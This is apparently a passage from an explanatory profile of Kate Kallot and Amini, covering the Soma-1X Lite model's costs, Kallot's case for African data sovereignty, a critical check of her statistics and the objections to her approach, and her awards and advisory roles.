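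Amini estimates that the model processes about 15,000 pages an hour on one GPU, at a cost of $0.22 per 1,000 pages. At that rate, a million pages would take about 67 hours and cost $220 in computing. Scanning the pages first would take much longer. If one person scanned a page a minute, a million pages would take nearly 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, not counting any repairs to fragile paper.

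Because the model is small, a government can run it on its own machines without sending confidential papers abroad. Amini has also released compressed versions that can run on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, though more slowly. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify the model, including commercially. Barbados could therefore keep using Soma even if it ended its contract with Amini, although it would need people who could maintain the model.

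## What does Kallot argue about data and AI, and what recognition has she received?

When Amini sold data about farmland, Kallot mostly argued in public that Africa lacked data. Now that the company builds systems for governments, she talks more about who controls the data and who profits from it.

In 2023, Kallot told TIME that a lack of data was one reason Africa had developed more slowly than the richer countries of the Global North. A year later, in UBS's *Addressing Africa's environmental data scarcity is key*, she said that missing information about the "first mile" of supply chains, such as farms, had also held back sustainability projects.

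By February 2025, Kallot was putting more weight on ownership. In an opinion article for Project Syndicate, which the vaccine alliance Gavi republished as *The Global South Needs to Own Its AI Revolution*, she compares the technology industry to a colonial economy (Kallot, 2025). She argues that people in poorer countries label the data that AI companies use for training, while companies in richer countries keep the control and the profits. In a September 2026 speech quoted by SDGCounting and Kickert, she said Africa had "always been the source, never the refinery" and called data the last resource that others were asking it to export raw.

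A country that sells crude oil and buys back petrol leaves the profits from refining abroad. Similarly, a country might give its records to a foreign AI company and later pay to use the resulting model. Unlike oil it has sold, the country still has its data after sharing them, but it risks losing income, skills and a say in how others use them.

### Her three steps for governments

Kallot usually takes a government through three steps, according to SDGCounting and Kickert. The government first digitises its records, which includes finding out what it has. "Do you even know how much data you have?" she asks officials. It then turns the records into intelligence that can inform a decision. Finally, it keeps the skills and the servers in the country so that the benefits stay there.

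A government with a paper land register could scan the pages and use a model such as Amini's Soma-1X Lite to convert them into a table of plots, owners and dates. Officials could then combine the table with a flood map to see which owners to warn. If local staff ran the system on local machines, the government could extend it to property tax without asking a foreign company.

The order makes sense, since no AI system can answer questions about a register that exists only on paper. SDGCounting and Kickert write that most of the AI pitches they heard around that month's UN General Assembly started at the second step or went straight to a product. But a government could complete the first two steps with a foreign cloud service, so the case for local servers needs separate evidence.

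### Are the data missing?

There is good evidence that they are. AI4D (2024), an African AI research programme, put English at 53% of content and African languages at 0.02%. It also found that most African countries have no satellite in orbit, although this matters less because free satellite images cover those countries.

Kallot argues that AI models trained on internet data do not represent the 2.6 billion people who are offline. That is about a third of the world's population, as she wrote in her article, not the "close to half" she mentioned in a keynote that July. Being offline is also an imprecise measure of who is unrepresented, because other people write about those who are offline, and someone who is online every day may speak a language that AI models handle badly. The language figures support her point better.

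Data can be "missing" for two reasons. It may never have been collected, as with the harvest on a small farm, or it may exist only on paper, as with an old geological survey sitting in a box. Digitising paper records helps only in the second case.

### Does the lack of data slow development?

This is harder to show, though it is plausible. For example, a farmer who cannot get insurance because data are lacking may also be unable to borrow. The Institute for Security Studies' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa* says the continent's growth "may hinge on better data collection and analysis". But this is a judgement rather than a measurement, and poverty could also cause the lack of data, because poor governments have less money for censuses and weather stations.

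Kallot's family history suggests another cause. In the July 2025 keynote, transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI in Africa* (2025), she said that her grandfather, a police chief in the Central African Republic, wondered why a country so rich in resources and talent had not developed like the places he had visited. The dictator Bokassa had him killed in 1969. In her account, this was because Bokassa feared officials who refused to join in corruption. Better data would not have solved that problem. Still, she told TIME only that data scarcity was "one of the reasons", which is much easier to defend than calling it the main one.

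In October 2025, Kallot predicted that AI would add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy over five years, Ma reported. That is roughly what the whole continent produces in a year. TechCabal's *Microsoft says AI could add $136 billion to Africa if data can* (2026) gives a figure about a twentieth as large. The two estimates may cover different countries and periods, but a gap this wide suggests that neither is a firm basis for policy.

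### Is local control the remedy?

United Nations University's *Africa's Artificial Intelligence Future Needs Local Roots* argues that local data centres can lower the cost of digital services, keep them running when an international cable breaks, and create skilled jobs. Many governments agree with Kallot's broader aim. At a UN ministers' meeting in Morocco in April 2026, participants backed storing, processing and governing African data within Africa, according to Africa Renewal's *Africa pushes for data sovereignty and digital Independence*.

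Africa does have a shortage of computing power. Kallot said in the keynote that the continent has 19% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity. The second figure matches an estimate by Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics. *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute Capacity* (Okonji, 2026) reports that estimate, along with a total of 500 to 600 megawatts in operation. The title of a UNDP article by the founders of two African AI networks describes the effect on developers: *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs*.

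Kallot says that whole regions are being left out "by design". Her figures show that they are left out, but not that anyone intended it. Companies tend to build data centres where they find customers, capital and reliable electricity, which could leave out the same regions without anyone planning it.

Microsoft offers a different remedy. Its representative Gyekye told TechCabal that the important question is who holds the encryption keys. A South African bank, for example, can run its systems on Microsoft's cloud but manage the keys itself, so Microsoft can't read the stored data without permission. This could give a government much of the control it wants without the cost of a data centre. But a server usually has to decrypt data to process it, and the arrangement does little to build local skills or help a country whose connection fails. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in this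 approach because it sells the cloud service.

### The 2% figure

In June 2025 Kallot said that Africa processes only 2% of its own data. In *Nairobi startup's bid to be 'operating system for global South'*, a report for the news agency AFP, Barfield attributes the figure to Kallot alone. rundownstudio repeated it in a podcast description without giving a source. The figure does not seem to come from a published study.

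It may have started as a different statistic, though this is only a guess. ADCA (2024), a report from the African data centre industry, put Africa's share of the world's co-location supply (data centre space rented to other organisations) at less than 2%, with more than half of that in South Africa. An older report, *Data centres in Africa*, gave a share of less than 1% in mid-2021. These figures compare Africa's capacity with the rest of the world's and do not show where African data go, but somebody could easily have confused the two.

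Other estimates are very different from Kallot's. Osuagwu reported in *Keeping African data on African soil* that 70% of data generated in Africa sits abroad, and Envisioning's *African Sovereign Cloud Infrastructure* estimates that 80% is processed and stored in Europe and the United States. That would leave 20 to 30% in Africa, at least ten times her figure. These numbers are not very reliable either. Osuagwu was writing about two companies that sell local hosting, and it is unclear whether "data" means files, transactions or volume. Data processing in Africa also includes work done on personal devices, such as a phone in Lagos sharpening a photo.

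Raji (2022) reports in *Where is Africa in the cloud?* that 70% of Nigerian government agencies host their data abroad, which is a narrower but clearer figure. It seems safe to say that much African data leaves the continent, but not that 98% does.

### Objections and her replies

One objection is that local servers would still depend on foreign chips and money. EUISS's *Africa's digital edge* (2026), a brief from the EU's security research institute, asks who finances, builds and maintains Africa's infrastructure as well as where the data are. Kenya's planned $1 billion data centre, for example, is meant partly for government services but is a deal with Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, according to the Institute for Security Studies. Chips are also expensive relative to local incomes. In Kenya, a single GPU costs 75% of annual GDP per person, according to GSMA's *Bridging the new digital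 divide*.

Kallot does not promise complete independence, and said in the keynote that there is "no way around" using global innovation. She favours smaller models, which need fewer chips. She told Barfield that the dispute between the US and China over advanced chips had so far had little effect on emerging economies, although they were becoming "some sort of battleground" for investment by companies such as Huawei and Microsoft. Her reply addresses how many chips a country needs better than where they come from. She also discussed financing on a podcast with Barbados's technology minister. Cheney (2026), in *How the global south can finance AI infrastructure on its own terms*, introduced it as a discussion of how small countries could regain financial and data sovereignty.

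Cost is a separate objection, because small national systems cannot spread their expenses over as many users as a global cloud company can. Raji lists cost and reliability among the reasons African governments and firms host data abroad. Techeconomy puts the price of a standard data centre at about $11.3 million per megawatt worldwide, and equipping one for AI can add $15 million to $25 million. At $11.3 million per megawatt, all of Amini's disclosed funding would pay for about half a megawatt.

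Kallot answers that countries do not need to spend "hundreds of billions of dollars". She points to Barbados, where Amini planned a very small data centre running on renewable energy. In her article she also proposes that countries share the work, with some hosting data centres and others running smaller processing sites. Sharing would cut costs, but it conflicts with the third step of her method, since some governments would have to keep their data in a neighbour's country. Onyeagoro (2026), in *Where Is Africa's Data Actually Being Stored?*, lists regional trust and more electricity among the things Africa needs to build.

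These systems also need skilled people to run them. Quartz's *The scramble for Africa's data* quotes a complaint that skilled cloud staff leave for Google, which pays more. Kallot argues that countries such as Kenya and the Philippines already have many young people with computer science training, but the industry too often offers them work labelling data. Her example is Clinton, a Nairobi data scientist who now leads data science at Amini. He is almost certainly Clinton Oduor, the former leader of tinyML Kenya, one of the groups in her NVIDIA programme. His appointment shows that a local company can attract skilled people, though it is little evidence of whether a government could keep them.

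The objection that most directly concerns Kallot's own company is that governments might swap dependence on a foreign technology giant for dependence on Amini. In *Building the Data Backbone for the Global South*, Amini says it wants all data in the Global South to run "with Amini as the backbone" within ten years. Kallot therefore has a commercial interest in persuading governments that they need the kind of infrastructure she sells. She has said that Amini wants the countries, not itself, to be "the heroes of the story", and she supports open-source software. The open licence of Soma-1X Lite is a more concrete answer, but a government that changed supplier would also need to move its databases, connections and servers. Whether it could do so depends on contracts that Amini does not appear to have published.

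### AI risk and regulation

The risks Kallot discusses are mainly economic and cultural. In *Kate Kallot, AI founder*, an episode of the BBC programme The Interview, she warned that companies were extracting data "for free" and that AI could repeat the models of the colonial period. In the keynote, she said that AI could help erase centuries of knowledge, culture and language, or be the most inclusive advance in history. She argued that communities should reject AI that does not serve them and adapt what is useful.

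She has not taken a clear public position on whether advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. She said that she had not founded Amini to build "artificial general intelligence or whatever that means", which suggests impatience with the subject.

Kallot wants governments to teach coding and AI literacy, support local start-ups through taxes and public programmes, and favour local computing power. She also wants poorer countries to help write international rules on AI. They often have little say in such rules. For example, the Center for Global Development notes that only seven of the 89 World Trade Organization members in a set of talks on electronic commerce were African.

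Kallot has criticised the "green AI" and "frugal AI" movements for implying that developers in poorer countries cannot be trusted to make sustainable choices. She appears to object to outsiders setting limits rather than to efficiency itself, since she praises small, efficient systems and told Barfield that limited computing power could encourage frugal inventions.

### Awards and advisory roles

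Kallot's earliest clearly documented award is the Rising Star prize in VentureBeat's Women in AI Awards, which she won in 2020 while at Arm. Her best-known recognition is her place on TIME's first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, published on 7 September 2023.

Jacobs (2023), in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, explains that editors and reporters spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources. They cut hundreds of nominations to 100 and interviewed nearly everyone they chose. They looked for industry leaders, people outside the industry working on ethical questions, and innovators using AI on social problems. Kallot, who was selected, fits best in the last group. The list reflects editors' judgement rather than a score, and when it came out Amini was less than a year old and had announced only $2 million in funding. Her selection is better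 evidence that journalists found her work promising than that it had already had a large effect.

Jacobs also disclosed that TIME's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups, as had Salesforce, the software company Marc Benioff runs. Twelve weeks after the list appeared, Amini announced the funding round that Salesforce's investment arm co-led. There is no sign that this affected TIME's choice in 2023, but Salesforce had already backed Amini when TIME honoured Kallot again in 2025.

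The second honour was a TIME100 Impact Award, which TIME (2026) describes as a prize for leaders who have made exceptional efforts to advance their fields and the wider world. TIME (2025) named Kallot as one of four recipients at its first Impact Awards in Abu Dhabi, held on 5 December. The others were the investor Alexis Ohanian, the brand executive Jamie Salter and Zak Brown, the head of the McLaren racing team.

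TIME's website also hosts *The Solutionaries*, a film about Amini that is advertising rather than journalism. SDGCounting and Kickert note that the Project Management Institute, a professional association, sponsored it. Kallot's remark about countries being the heroes comes from this film.

Biographies are less precise about two other honours. Africa CEO Forum and MWC Barcelona, a mobile industry conference, call Kallot a World Economic Forum "Tech Pioneer". The World Economic Forum gives that status to young companies, so the recipient was most likely Amini. Africa CEO Forum also calls her One Young World's Entrepreneur of the Year for 2024, but a UN Global Compact biography describes her as one of several winners that year.

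According to the same UN Global Compact biography, Kallot is a vice-chair of the environment and energy commission of the International Chamber of Commerce, a global business organisation, and a member of the AI advisory council of EY, the accounting and consulting firm.
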